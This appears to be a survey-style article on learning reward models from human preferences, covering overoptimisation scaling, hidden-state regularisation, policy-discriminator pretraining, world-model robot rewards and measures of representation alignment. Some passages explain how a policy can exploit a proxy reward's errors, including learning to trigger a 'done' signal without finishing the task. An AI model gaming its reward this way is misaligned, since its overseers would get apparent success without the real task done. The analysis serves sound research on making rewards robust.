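The argument assumes, for simplicity, that the quality of every possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of m such draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. A policy can't expect to do better than the best answer it has information about. Separately, a divergence of K limits the gain to σ√(2K), however good the information. The policy should therefore be allowed to drift to about K = log(pM), where p is the share of all possible answers that suit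 a given prompt. A lower limit would waste information from the comparisons, and a higher one would risk the policy following the proxy's errors.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and, for each proxy, found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Plain log M did almost as well at 99.0%, while √M explained 80.3% and M 57.1%. For the two larger proxies, √log M was significantly better than all three alternatives. The general shape persisted when noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

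If the rule is right, further improvement soon requires far more data. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by the same proportion again would take about 63 billion comparisons.

However, the good fit doesn't confirm that the simplified world is accurate. In that world, a comparison gives information only about the answers being compared. The real proxies had to score answers to 128 prompts that weren't in their training data, which they could do only by learning something that answers have in common.

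This experiment also provides little evidence about new agents. All the training and test answers came from the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. Searching harder among a familiar model's answers is an easier test than judging a policy that has changed. Malik and colleagues' PPO results show how much results on the two tests can differ. Few studies directly measure accuracy on answers from newer or stronger policies, so most of the evidence comes from tests on unfamiliar datasets or from the results of training.

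### Protecting the encoder's features

One possible cause of poor generalisation is the way the reward head starts. Its weights are random, so the first training steps adapt the encoder to an arbitrary projection and can damage features that would have been useful later. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, therefore keep the original next-word head alongside the new one. Both heads read the same hidden states, and the training loss is

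(1 − α) × comparison loss + α × text-generation loss.

The second part penalises changes that would make the hidden states less useful for generating text. Yang and colleagues derive it by imagining an adversarial policy optimised for high scores from the reward model while staying close to a reference model. Under some assumptions, training the reward model to do well against this adversary leads to two text-generation losses: the DPO loss, which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and a supervised loss, which makes the preferred answer more probable without comparing it to the rejected one. The supervised version is the simplest and was the most stable in their tests.

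They built reward models on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and trained them on either 400,000 or 40,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. The table gives accuracy in per cent on held-out comparisons from the same collection and on two datasets with different prompts and answers.

| Reward model | Comparisons | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, only the head trained | 400,000 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
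| Standard training | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| With supervised text loss | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| Frozen encoder, only the head trained | 40,000 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Standard training | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 40,000 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| With supervised text loss | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

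The text loss helped much more on HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, than on familiar data. The gain on MT-Bench, the other unfamiliar dataset, was smaller. With 40,000 comparisons, the text loss beat standard training with 400,000 on both unfamiliar datasets. With 400,000 comparisons, the ensemble did slightly better than the text loss on MT-Bench, but it required training three models.

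The frozen encoder did worst, and ten times as much data didn't help it on Unified-Feedback. The pretrained features were not enough for this task, at least in a form a small head could use. The encoder has to change, but not so much that it loses what it learned in pretraining.

Yang and colleagues also report that their method reduced overoptimisation under best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They took the true score from a larger reward model, as Gao and colleagues did.

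A single score can't satisfy people who disagree, even if the encoder preserves every useful feature. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers. Two thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. If the encoder can't distinguish the first answer from the third, the reward model has to predict an even split between them. If the encoder can distinguish all three, the reward model still can't match the preferences, because its score differences around the loop must add up to zero, and matching the preferences would require them to add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.1.

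Dong and colleagues prove that the avoidable part of the comparison loss is exactly the sum of these two losses. A richer representation discards less information but can expose more disagreements that no single score can express. On three datasets of real preferences, the total loss was often lowest for a medium-sized representation.

That result doesn't show that extra features are harmful in themselves. If the larger representation includes everything in the smaller one, a flexible enough head could ignore the additions and reproduce the old scores, so the best attainable loss can't rise. Where Dong and colleagues saw the loss rise, the cause must be limits in the head, the amount of data or the training.

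### Learning to tell policies apart

Another remedy gives the reward model a second round of pretraining, designed for judging behaviour. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, call their method POLAR, short for policy discriminative learning. It relies on a link between rewards and policies. If a policy maximises a reward r minus β times the KL divergence from its starting point, the best policy π* satisfies

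r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt,

where π₀ is the starting policy. Each reward therefore corresponds to a difference between two policies, and Dou and colleagues conclude that a reward model can learn to measure such differences before anyone tells it which policies are good.

In pretraining, they collect answers from many language models. Each training example has a prompt, two answers A₁ and A₂ from one model and an answer B₁ from another. The reward model takes two answers at a time, and its loss is

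−log σ(r(x,A₁,A₂) − r(x,A₁,B₁)).

It therefore learns to score a pair of answers higher when both come from the same model than when they come from different models. This requires no human labels, so the dataset can be very large.

The model is then trained on human judgements. One policy writes three answers to a prompt, and a person ranks them. The best answer becomes the reference, and the model learns to score the second-best higher than the worst when it compares each with the reference. During reinforcement learning, the reward for a new answer also depends on how it compares with a reference answer to the same prompt.

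Dou and colleagues report large gains over the best existing reward models. Accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 54.8% to 81.0% on science and mathematics tasks, and from 57.9% to 85.5% in creative writing. Their 7-billion-parameter model was on average 5.8 points more accurate than a 72-billion-parameter competitor. Training with it raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on 20 benchmarks from 47.36% to 56.33%, and that of Qwen2.5 32B from 64.49% to 70.47%. The Qwen result is evidence that a reward model can improve a policy more than four times its size.

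The reference answer may account for part of these gains. A model given the correct result of a calculation can grade other answers far more easily than one that has to work it out, and an ordinary reward model isn't given a reference. A person or a strong language model also has to supply a good reference for every training prompt.

The reference may become a limitation once the policy's answers surpass it. Pretraining teaches the reward model to reward similarity, so a better but very different answer could score lower than a mediocre imitation. Fine-tuning can't fully correct this, because the reference is always the best of the three answers. The features that distinguish language models also need not be the ones people care about. The reward model could tell language models apart by the length, layout or recurring phrases of their answers. Dou and colleagues rely on the human rankings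 to change what counts as similar.

### Refreshing the comparisons

The most direct remedy for drift is to compare the current policy's answers and train a new reward model on the results. Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the gains add up to

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

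Refreshing the reward model therefore adds βd log k to the gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain from a single reward model peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and falls to zero by d = 7.4. Four rounds covering the same total distance gain about 1.28 each, for a total of 5.1.

Gao and colleagues did not test this calculation with an experiment. It assumes that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. It also implies that the gain grows without limit as the number of rounds increases, so it must fail at some point, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. New comparisons reduce only the decline that β describes, and don't recover the gain lost to ordinary noise, which is part of α.

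If Aouad and colleagues' rule holds in each round, spreading a fixed number of comparisons over several rounds loses little. Dividing 300,000 comparisons into four batches of 75,000 lowers √log M by only 6%. But the HalfCheetah experiments suggest that comparisons from a competent policy can produce a reward model that is bad at training an untrained one. Refreshing the reward model with new comparisons keeps it accurate for the policy currently in training, but anyone who wants to train a new agent from scratch later would presumably need to keep the early comparisons as well.

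### Where programs do the checking

For some tasks, developers have stopped using learned reward models. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods for language models, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose developers rewarded it according to fixed rules for accuracy and format. For code, a compiler or a set of tests can supply the reward.

A program that checks the final number in a calculation gives the same verdict whichever model wrote the answer, so its accuracy doesn't depend on how the policy has changed. But it checks only what its programmer thought to check. A correct number at the end of a nonsensical derivation would pass, and code can pass every test and still fail on an untested case.

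According to Dou and colleagues, rules work for reasoning and coding tasks with answers that a program can verify, but they are hard to write for open-ended tasks such as writing and translation. Developers still need some learned judgement for those tasks, though it doesn't have to be a single score from a linear head. According to Wu, generative reward models, which write a critique of the answer, have become more popular because they can use the reasoning ability of large models. Wu adds that a learned reward model can be reused across tasks, while rules usually work for only one.

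### General-purpose rewards for robots

Programs can check robot tasks more easily in a simulator than in the real world. In a simulator, a program can read the exact position of every object, but a robot in a kitchen may have only camera images. A reward model that could judge any task from video would spare engineers from writing a new reward for each task.

Tang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *RoboScape-R*, build such a reward from two world models, which are networks that predict the next frame of a video. Both also predict a "done" signal, which indicates whether the robot has finished the task. The method works as follows:

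1. One world model receives the first camera image and an instruction, such as "pick up the garlic and place it on the plate". It generates a video of the task until its done signal passes a threshold, and the frame at that point becomes the goal image.
2. The policy chooses an action, and the other world model predicts what the camera would show next.
3. The policy receives a dense reward for how closely this predicted image resembles the goal image, plus a reward of 1 if the second model's done signal passes its own threshold.

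The policy thus practises inside a predicted video, and people don't have to compare or score its attempts. Tang and colleagues trained the world models on more than 300,000 simulated trajectories across four tasks, half of them efficient and half with detours or disturbances. They combined 20 objects, two containers and two tables into 80 scenes and kept a fifth of them for testing.

They then trained OpenVLA, a large pretrained robot policy, and measured how often it succeeded in unfamiliar scenes in the simulator.

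| Task | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning in the simulator, hand-written reward | Reinforcement learning in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 47.5% | 54.5% | 84.1% |
| Push | 84.0% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Pull | 12.5% | 39.6% | 85.8% |
| Move to target | 24.5% | 41.5% | 82.1% |

In familiar scenes, the two kinds of reinforcement learning were much closer, at 92.5% and 95.5% for pick and place. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the policy in the world model also practised in several scenes, while the one in the simulator practised in only one. Tang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to this variety.

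A test with two tasks at once gives clearer evidence for a common reward. With a separate hand-written reward for each task, success at picking and placing a pepper rose from 74.4% to 95.0%, but success at moving it to a target fell from 77.0% to 64.0%. With the world model's reward, both improved, to 93.1% and 85.9%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hand-written rewards gave the policy conflicting signals because they were not on a common scale.

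Tang and colleagues tested the reward itself much less, plotting the scores from four kinds of reward during one successful attempt in an unfamiliar scene. Their reward and the hand-written one gave sensible scores, while a reward head trained on the world model's internal features did worse, and a separate small network that scored images did worst. A single success can't show whether a reward model also recognises failure, which may be difficult because an image with the garlic just beside the plate may look very much like the goal image. A done signal that appears too early would be worse still, because the policy could learn to trigger it without finishing the task.

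The scenes were also only moderately new. Tang and colleagues say in the main text that the scenes included unfamiliar objects, but in the supplement they describe new combinations of familiar objects and containers. The predicted video stays reliable for only about 300 frames, or 12 seconds, which they acknowledge rules out long tasks such as folding clothes. Their results don't show whether the reward would work for a different robot or with a real camera.

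### Distances between hidden states

Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, measured how far apart pairs of answers are in a reward model's last hidden layer and how much their rewards differ. The correlation between the two was 0.873 and 0.861 in two recent reward models, built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 0.712 in an older one, Eurus-RM-7B. Answers that are close together in the hidden layer therefore tend to receive similar scores.

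They use this to reduce noise in the reward. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and the method moves the scores of answers with similar hidden states closer together. If r is the list of original scores, the new list is

(I + λL)⁻¹r,

where I is the identity matrix, L is computed from the similarities between the answers and λ controls the amount of smoothing. For example, two answers with scores of 3 and 0, a similarity of 0.5 and λ = 1 receive new scores of 2.25 and 0.75.

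With the Llama-based reward model, a policy trained on the smoothed scores won 57.8% of its comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, up from 51.5% with ordinary training. The gain was 5.8 points with the Qwen-based reward model and 2.9 with Eurus. Li and colleagues see a link between the strength of the correlation and the size of the gain, but three reward models are too few to establish one. Other language models, not people, judged the answers.

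The correlation by itself gives almost no information about human features, because both quantities come from the reward model. Part of the correlation follows from the model's design, since the head is a linear projection and must give nearly the same score to two answers with nearly the same hidden state, whether or not that score is right. A reward model that had learned to favour long answers could have the same high correlation.

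A very high correlation could even be a bad sign. In the mug task, with a weight of 2 on clearance and 1 on uprightness, a level mug directly over the laptop scores 1, and so does a tipped mug with a clearance of 0.5. A representation that keeps the two features separate puts these carries 1.12 apart although their rewards are equal, and such pairs lower the correlation. If the hidden states varied only in the direction of the score, the correlation would be perfect, but nobody could recover clearance or uprightness from them.

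The models that Li and colleagues studied have not collapsed that far. When they grouped answers by score alone, the smoothing hardly helped. Grouping them by the policy's hidden states helped somewhat, and grouping them by the reward model's hidden states helped most. Assigning the reward model's hidden states to the wrong answers made the policy worse than ordinary training did. The hidden layer therefore contains useful information that the score leaves out. Testing whether that information includes a particular human feature would require answers that differ in that feature and little else, and people to identify them.

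## What does it mean for a representation to match what people care about?

To test whether a representation matches a person's features, researchers need a definition of a match. Bobu and colleagues give one for robots. They start with the fact that a person and a robot observe the same state differently. As the arm carries the mug, the person sees the table from a chair, while the robot receives joint angles and camera images. Here o_H denotes the person's observations so far, and o_R denotes the robot's.

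Bobu and colleagues assume, based on work in psychology and neuroscience, that people attend to what matters for the task and ignore much of the rest. The person's representation φ_H turns o_H into these task-relevant quantities, and the person's reward depends only on them. The robot has its own representation, φ_R, and its reward model depends only on φ_R(o_R).

When the two representations differ, the robot misreads what the person tells it. Suppose the person judges carries by clearance from the laptop and by uprightness, with weights of 2 and 1 as before, but φ_R contains only clearance. One carry has a clearance of 0.5 and a tipped mug, so the person's reward for it is 1. Another has a clearance of 0.4 and a level mug, so its reward is 1.8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person chooses the level mug about 69% of the time. In φ_R, the chosen carry differs only in passing closer to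 the laptop, so the robot infers that the person wants the mug near the laptop. More answers like this would make the robot more certain of that.

### Four requirements

Bobu and colleagues ask four things of the robot's representation:

1. It should be complete, so that some reward function on top of it can express what the person wants.
2. It should be minimal, leaving out aspects that are irrelevant to the task and could cause spurious correlations.
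3. The person's representation should be easy to recover from it, so that teaching the robot takes little time and effort.
4. It should be interpretable, so that people can understand and check what the robot takes into account.

The first two conflict when nobody knows exactly which features matter, because any feature an engineer adds as a precaution may be irrelevant.

### The measure

Bobu and colleagues combine the first three requirements in one score for how well φ_R aligns with φ_H:

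ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R).

The matrix F predicts each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the robot's. The formula uses the F that gives the smallest total squared error across sequences of states. The score falls as this error grows, and it falls by a further λ for each dimension of the robot's representation. A higher score means better alignment.

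The restriction to weighted sums represents the requirement that the person's features be easy to recover. A large neural network might recover them from almost any detailed set of observations, but fitting it could take many labels from the person. Interpretability has no separate term. Bobu and colleagues argue that it takes little extra work once F is known, because the robot can show the person examples labelled with its estimates of their features. The person would still need those estimates in an understandable form, such as words or pictures.

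Suppose the person's two features, clearance and uprightness, have the values (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (0,0) in four states, and λ is 0.1. If φ_R contains only clearance, F recovers clearance perfectly. Its best estimate of uprightness is half the clearance, which gives squared errors of 0.25, 1, 0.25 and 0. These total 1.5, so with the penalty for one dimension the score is −1.6. If φ_R contains both features, the error is zero and the score is −0.2. Adding three irrelevant dimensions to this φ_R lowers the score to −0.5.

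The ranking depends on λ. Clearance alone scores −1.5 − λ and both features together score −2λ, so when λ is above 1.5, leaving out a feature that the person cares about gives a higher score. This threshold also depends on the units and the number of states. If uprightness ran from 0 to 0.1 instead of from 0 to 1, leaving it out would add only 0.015 to the error. Even with λ at 0.1, clearance alone would then score higher, at −0.115 against −0.2.

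Bobu and colleagues let the designer choose λ. When they apply the measure to data from two earlier studies, they set λ to 0.0001. At that value, a thousand irrelevant dimensions would change the score in the four-state example by only 0.1. They also acknowledge that they offer no practical way to find the φ_R with the best score, so the formula can only compare candidates that someone has already proposed.

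### Four kinds of representation

Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on robot learning and sorted the representations in them into four kinds, each of which needs human effort in a different part of the process.

| Representation | What it gains | What can go wrong | Where the human effort goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Keeps everything the sensors record | Very many dimensions, spurious correlations, hard to interpret | Large and varied task data |
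| Feature set | Each dimension has a meaning, and learning needs less data | Missing, irrelevant or badly learned features | Naming and teaching each feature |
| Learned embedding | Few dimensions, which nobody has to name | The dimensions may not match anything people use | Designing training tasks, or supervising the embedding |
| Graph of objects and relations | Easy to inspect, and includes relations such as "on top of" | Missing objects or relations | Building and maintaining the graph |

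Raw observations such as images are the most complete representation, but a reward model that works directly on them has to learn from the person's answers both what matters and how much. Bobu and colleagues note that good results across varied conditions can take thousands of demonstrations for each task. Training on many related tasks first can reduce that number by helping the robot adapt quickly to a new one. But someone then has to anticipate the new tasks, which is much the same problem as anticipating the features.

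A feature set avoids that burden only if it contains the right features. A person can teach a missing feature by guiding the arm from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak. Each new feature adds one dimension. Graphs grow faster, because ten objects form 45 pairs that might need a relation, and 20 form 190.

Methods for learning embeddings differ in how much they involve people. Unsupervised methods train a network on a substitute task, such as reconstructing an image or predicting what the robot will observe next, and keep the network's internal representation. The designer hopes that whatever helps with the substitute task also matters to the user. Image reconstruction, however, rewards a network more for recording the pattern on a tablecloth, which takes up many pixels, than for recording a slight tilt of the mug. In supervised methods, people answer questions about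 the representation itself, such as which behaviours seem similar to them. These methods are more likely to capture the features people care about, but they take more of people's time.

Few studies have measured the alignment of these representations, and Bobu and colleagues found none that included graphs. They report that in *Latent Space Alignment Using Adversarially Guided Self-Play* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2022), embeddings trained on both human task data and substitute tasks aligned up to 60% better than raw observations. However, the two baselines that Tucker and colleagues introduce are both learned representations, not raw observations, so the 60% figure depends on Bobu and colleagues' interpretation of the results. The agents in Tucker and colleagues' study also learned to classify inputs, such as handwritten digits, rather than to score behaviour.

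### Does a person have one representation, and can anyone measure it?

The formula treats φ_H as fixed. *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a 2023 review by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, points out that the brain's response to a stimulus changes with repetition, attention, context and time. Researchers who compare brains with neural networks therefore have to treat one response, or an average, as the representation. Similarly, someone who watches only the laptop may start to watch the tilt of the mug after the first spill, and a robot that matched their earlier representation could then be missing a feature.

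Representations also depend on the task. Tucker and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, which a person might group by digit for one purpose and into odd and even for another. Bobu and colleagues allow for this by letting φ_H cover everything that matters in any of the person's tasks, so some features will be irrelevant to each individual task. In an earlier position paper, *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng (2022) warn that such features are often related to relevant ones, so spurious correlations can return. They suggest selecting a subset of features for each task, perhaps by asking the person.

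When there are several users, Bobu and colleagues propose merging everyone's features, aligning with each person separately, or merging first and specialising later. If ten people each use five features, two shared by everyone and three unique to that person, the merged representation has 32 features, 27 of which are irrelevant to any given person.

Separate representations avoid this but need enough data from each person. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), each user provides only a few noisy labels on segments of behaviour. The method therefore trains one encoder on trajectories from all users without using their labels, freezes it, and fits a separate decoder for each cluster of similar users. The decoders can weigh features differently for different clusters, but none can use a feature that the shared encoder lacks.

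Even a perfectly stable φ_H would be hard to measure. The formula needs its numerical values, and Tucker and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how to put a person's encoding into numbers. Asking people for the values directly works poorly because, as Bobu and Peng note, people are imprecise at such labelling. Bobu and colleagues can compute their score for the two earlier studies only because φ_H there is a known list of one to four features. A robot in a kitchen would have to find out what the features are.

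Tucker and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of a representation instead. They give one agent's encoding to the other agent's classifier, do the same in the other direction, and count the correct answers. A person can take the place of one agent, since nobody has to look inside the person's head. But the test can miss differences that don't change an answer. A robot that encodes tilt crudely might pass if every mug in the test is either level or upside down.

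Cognitive scientists use another method, inferring the features from many simple judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Hebart and colleagues, who showed people three images at a time and asked which was the odd one out. From 1.46 million answers about 1,854 kinds of object, the researchers derived 49 interpretable dimensions that predict individual choices well. This is good evidence that φ_H describes something real, at least for everyday objects. But the answers were pooled from many people, and no single user will answer a million questions.

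A robot could also look for signs of misalignment in the person's ordinary feedback. If no reward built on φ_R explains the person's answers, φ_R may lack a feature. But Bobu and Peng point out that a careless person also gives answers that no reward explains, and that separating the two causes takes more data than a robot has during a conversation. They add that a very flexible φ_R can explain almost any small set of answers using the wrong features, so the robot doesn't detect the misalignment.

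### Is linear recovery the right standard?

Linear recovery is one of several ways to compare representations. The usual tool in cognitive science and neuroscience is representational similarity analysis (RSA). A researcher shows the same items to two systems, measures the distance between every pair of items within each system, and correlates the two lists of distances. Two systems match if the same pairs are close together in both. RSA doesn't require predicting one system's features from the other's.

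Both methods can be applied to the four states, using ordinary straight-line distances and the Pearson correlation for RSA:

| Robot's representation | Alignment score, λ = 0.1 | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance only | −1.6 | 0.50 |
| Clearance and uprightness | −0.2 | 1 |
| Clearance multiplied by ten, and uprightness | −0.2 | 0.50 |
| Closeness (1 minus clearance) and uprightness | −1.53 | 1 |

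In the third row, F divides clearance by ten, so the score is as good as before. But clearance now dominates the distances, and tilting the mug barely changes them. By RSA, this representation is no better than one without uprightness. Muttenthaler and colleagues give a similar example with two systems that encode the same two signals. One uses 99% of its neurons for the first signal and 1% for the second, and the other does the reverse. Regression would count them as identical and RSA as very dissimilar.

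Either verdict can be right for a reward model, depending on the number of comparisons. With many comparisons, the head can learn suitable weights for both features, and the stretching does no harm. With few, a learner biased toward small weights will fit as much of the data as it can using the stretched clearance feature, and may give too little weight to uprightness. A feature being linearly recoverable therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner will use it.

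In the last row, closeness carries exactly the same information as clearance, but F has no constant term and can't turn one into the other, so the score is almost as low as when uprightness is missing. The formula can therefore lower the score more for a harmless choice of coding than for three irrelevant features. An easy fix is to add a dimension that always equals 1, which raises the score to −0.3.

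The standard can also be far too lenient. If φ_R assigns four random numbers, unrelated to the mug or the laptop, to each of the four states, F can almost always predict both human features exactly, because it has four weights for each feature and only four states to fit. This representation scores −0.4, better than the −0.5 for one with both true features and three irrelevant dimensions. Bobu and colleagues rule this out in principle by summing over all states, but anyone who computes the score has to use a sample. Muttenthaler and colleagues stress that a fitted mapping must be tested on data not used to fit it, and random numbers would fail that test.

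Held-out data don't help if slow movement and a level mug go together in every sample, because a representation that captures slowness instead of uprightness will still score perfectly. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the same problem in vision research. Shape and texture are strongly correlated in natural photographs, which can hide that people rely on one and neural networks on the other. They recommend varied data, with both natural items and controlled ones that break such correlations. For the robot, that means including slow movements that spill and fast ones that keep the mug level.

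There is still a good case for linear recovery. Muttenthaler and colleagues report an earlier finding that most of the vision models tested aligned poorly with human similarity judgements, but that a learned linear transformation could close much of the gap. The models apparently held much of the right information but weighted it wrongly, and RSA alone would have given them low scores for this. Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend using several measures where possible and checking whether they agree.

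### Do fewer dimensions mean fewer irrelevant features?

The penalty in the formula depends on the number of dimensions, regardless of how much irrelevant content they carry. In the example, three dimensions of pure sensor noise add 0.3 to the penalty, and a single dimension for the arm's speed adds 0.1. Yet speed is more dangerous if it can serve as a proxy for uprightness, while noise unrelated to the answers mostly increases the amount of data needed. Three exact copies of clearance would also raise the penalty as much as three irrelevant features, although they add no information.

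A single dimension of an embedding can mix clearance with the lighting, the table edge and the arm's posture. If F can recover both human features exactly from only two dimensions, those features determine both dimensions, so the embedding contains no other information. In practice recovery is approximate and an embedding usually has more dimensions than the person has features, so the number of dimensions gives little indication of how much irrelevant information the embedding contains. A more direct test would hold the person's features fixed, change something irrelevant such as the lighting, and measure how much φ_R changes.

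### How much has to match?

Two systems can behave identically with very different representations, as Muttenthaler and colleagues illustrate with two sorting algorithms that produce the same list by different steps. Similar representations don't guarantee similar behaviour either. Better alignment with human representations also doesn't always help a system learn. Muttenthaler and colleagues summarise a U-shaped result from *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), in which highly aligned and highly misaligned models both generalised well from few examples, while models in between needed much more data. If robots follow the same pattern, partly improving a robot's alignment could make it learn worse until its alignment improves further.

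Mastrogiovanni (2026), in *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents*, argues that two agents need to resolve a disagreement only if it can change the outcome of their task. Suppose two robots each estimate when an object will reach a hand-off point, and they can check only the difference between their estimates. If they just have to act at the same moment, it doesn't matter if both estimates are two seconds late. If the same robots, with the same representations, have to catch the object, the error matters, and they need exactly one more piece of information from the world, such as the sight of the object passing a landmark. The argument is theoretical and uses only these two toy scenarios, but the principle also applies to rewards.

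A one-dimensional representation equal to 2 × clearance + uprightness would let the robot rank every carry exactly as the first user does. It scores only −1.17 on Bobu and colleagues' formula because F can't separate the two features. The formula is therefore too strict for one user with fixed weights. That strictness makes sense if the robot has to serve someone with different weights, because the robot can't reweight the two features once they have been added together. How much of φ_H a robot needs depends on which users and tasks it will meet later, and the formula has no term for that.

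Matching the person's representation perfectly may also not be enough. Mastrogiovanni notes that two agents may agree completely and both miss the hand-off because they share an error. In the kitchen, the person may not know that the mug has a hairline crack on the side facing the robot's camera. A representation that matched the person's exactly would leave the crack out. For such cases, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot teach the person about the missing feature, so that both can end up with a fuller representation than either had at the start.

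## How can a person teach a reward model one feature at a time?

In *Aligning Robot and Human Representations*, Bobu describes an assistive robot that moved a cup to within inches of her face. The movement caused no collision and the robot had no feature for personal space, so its reward did not penalise the movement. When someone pushes the robot's arm away in a case like this, a standard learner wrongly changes the weight on a feature it already has, such as the height of the cup above the table. The robot has to recognise that a feature is missing before a person can teach it that feature.

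### Detecting a missing feature

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, measure how well any reward over the known features explains what a person did. They assume that the person chooses trajectory τ with probability

P(τ | θ, β) = exp(β R(τ)) / Σ exp(β R(τ′)),

where θ holds the weights on the features, R is the reward with those weights and the sum runs over all the trajectories τ′ that the person could have chosen. The parameter β describes how closely the person's choices follow the reward. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best trajectory. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights and treat it as the robot's confidence in its features. (Doubling all the weights has the same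 effect as doubling β, so they keep the length of θ at 1.)

Suppose the robot knows only clearance from the laptop, and the arm can take three routes, with clearances of 0, 0.5 and 1. The weight on clearance can then be only 1 or −1. If the person takes the widest route, a weight of 1 gives that choice a probability of 33% at β = 0, 67% at β = 2 and 99% at β = 10, so the robot infers a high β. But if the person takes the middle route because the widest one passes too close to their face, neither weight makes that choice the best. Under either weight, its probability is 33% at β = 0, 24% at β = 2 and 0.7% at β = 10. The best estimate of β is therefore 0, which suggests that clearance doesn't explain the choice.

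To test the idea, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a real seven-jointed robot arm while it carried a cup of coffee past a laptop, from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and closeness to the laptop. It considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β, and used 1,500 sample trajectories to approximate the sum.

| What people had to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
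|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in all weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No | From some demonstrations, high confidence that people wanted to avoid the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right one from all 12 together |

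The last two rows show the two ways detection can fail. In the third row, some people who kept the cup away from their body also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot could wrongly explain their movements as avoiding the laptop. Other people in the same test passed close to the laptop, and pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence. In the fourth row, the robot's feature added up the cup's height at every step, so the mathematically best movement was to drop the cup to the table at once and slide it along. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which the robot treated as error.

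Corrections require a faster estimate, because the arm is already moving. When a person pushes it, the robot works out how the push changes the features of the trajectory, then finds the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount. The estimate is

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is the person's push, u* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight that people are assumed to put on saving effort. For simplicity, take a push with only two directions and a robot that knows only the cup's height. A push of 3 units down and 1 sideways has a squared size of 10. Pushing 3 units straight down would have changed the height as much, with a squared size of 9, so the wasted effort is 1. A push of 3 down and 4 sideways wastes 25 − 9 = 16, which makes the confidence 16 times lower. The sideways effort probably had a purpose that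 the robot has no feature for.

The robot can then scale down each change in its weights according to the probability that its features explain the correction. Bobu and colleagues used pushes from 12 more people to learn which values of β indicate that the features explain a correction, and tested the full method live with another 12. When people corrected a feature that the robot lacked, the arm ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than with a fixed β. There was no significant difference when the robot had the feature. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes with the full method. But the robot can only ignore a correction that its features don't explain, so a cup held at the wrong angle stayed that way.

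### Feature traces

*Feature expansive reward learning* (FERL) adds the missing step. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, the arm stops when its confidence in a correction falls below a threshold, and the person teaches it a new feature. People are unreliable when they have to put numbers on a feature, so the method asks for feature traces, which are movements along which the feature steadily decreases. To teach closeness to the laptop, the reverse of clearance:

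1. The person places the mug directly above the laptop, where closeness is highest, and guides the arm away until the distance seems safe. The robot records the states along the way.
2. The person repeats this in different directions and from different heights.
3. The robot splits each trace into ordered pairs. Every state should have a higher value than every later state in the same trace, so a trace of ten states gives 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs.
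4. The robot also forms equivalent pairs. All traces should start at the same high value and end at the same low one, so ten traces give 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends.
5. A small neural network φ learns to give each state a value that fits these pairs.
6. The robot adds φ to its features with a weight of zero, returns to the correction that it couldn't explain, and uses it to adjust the weight.

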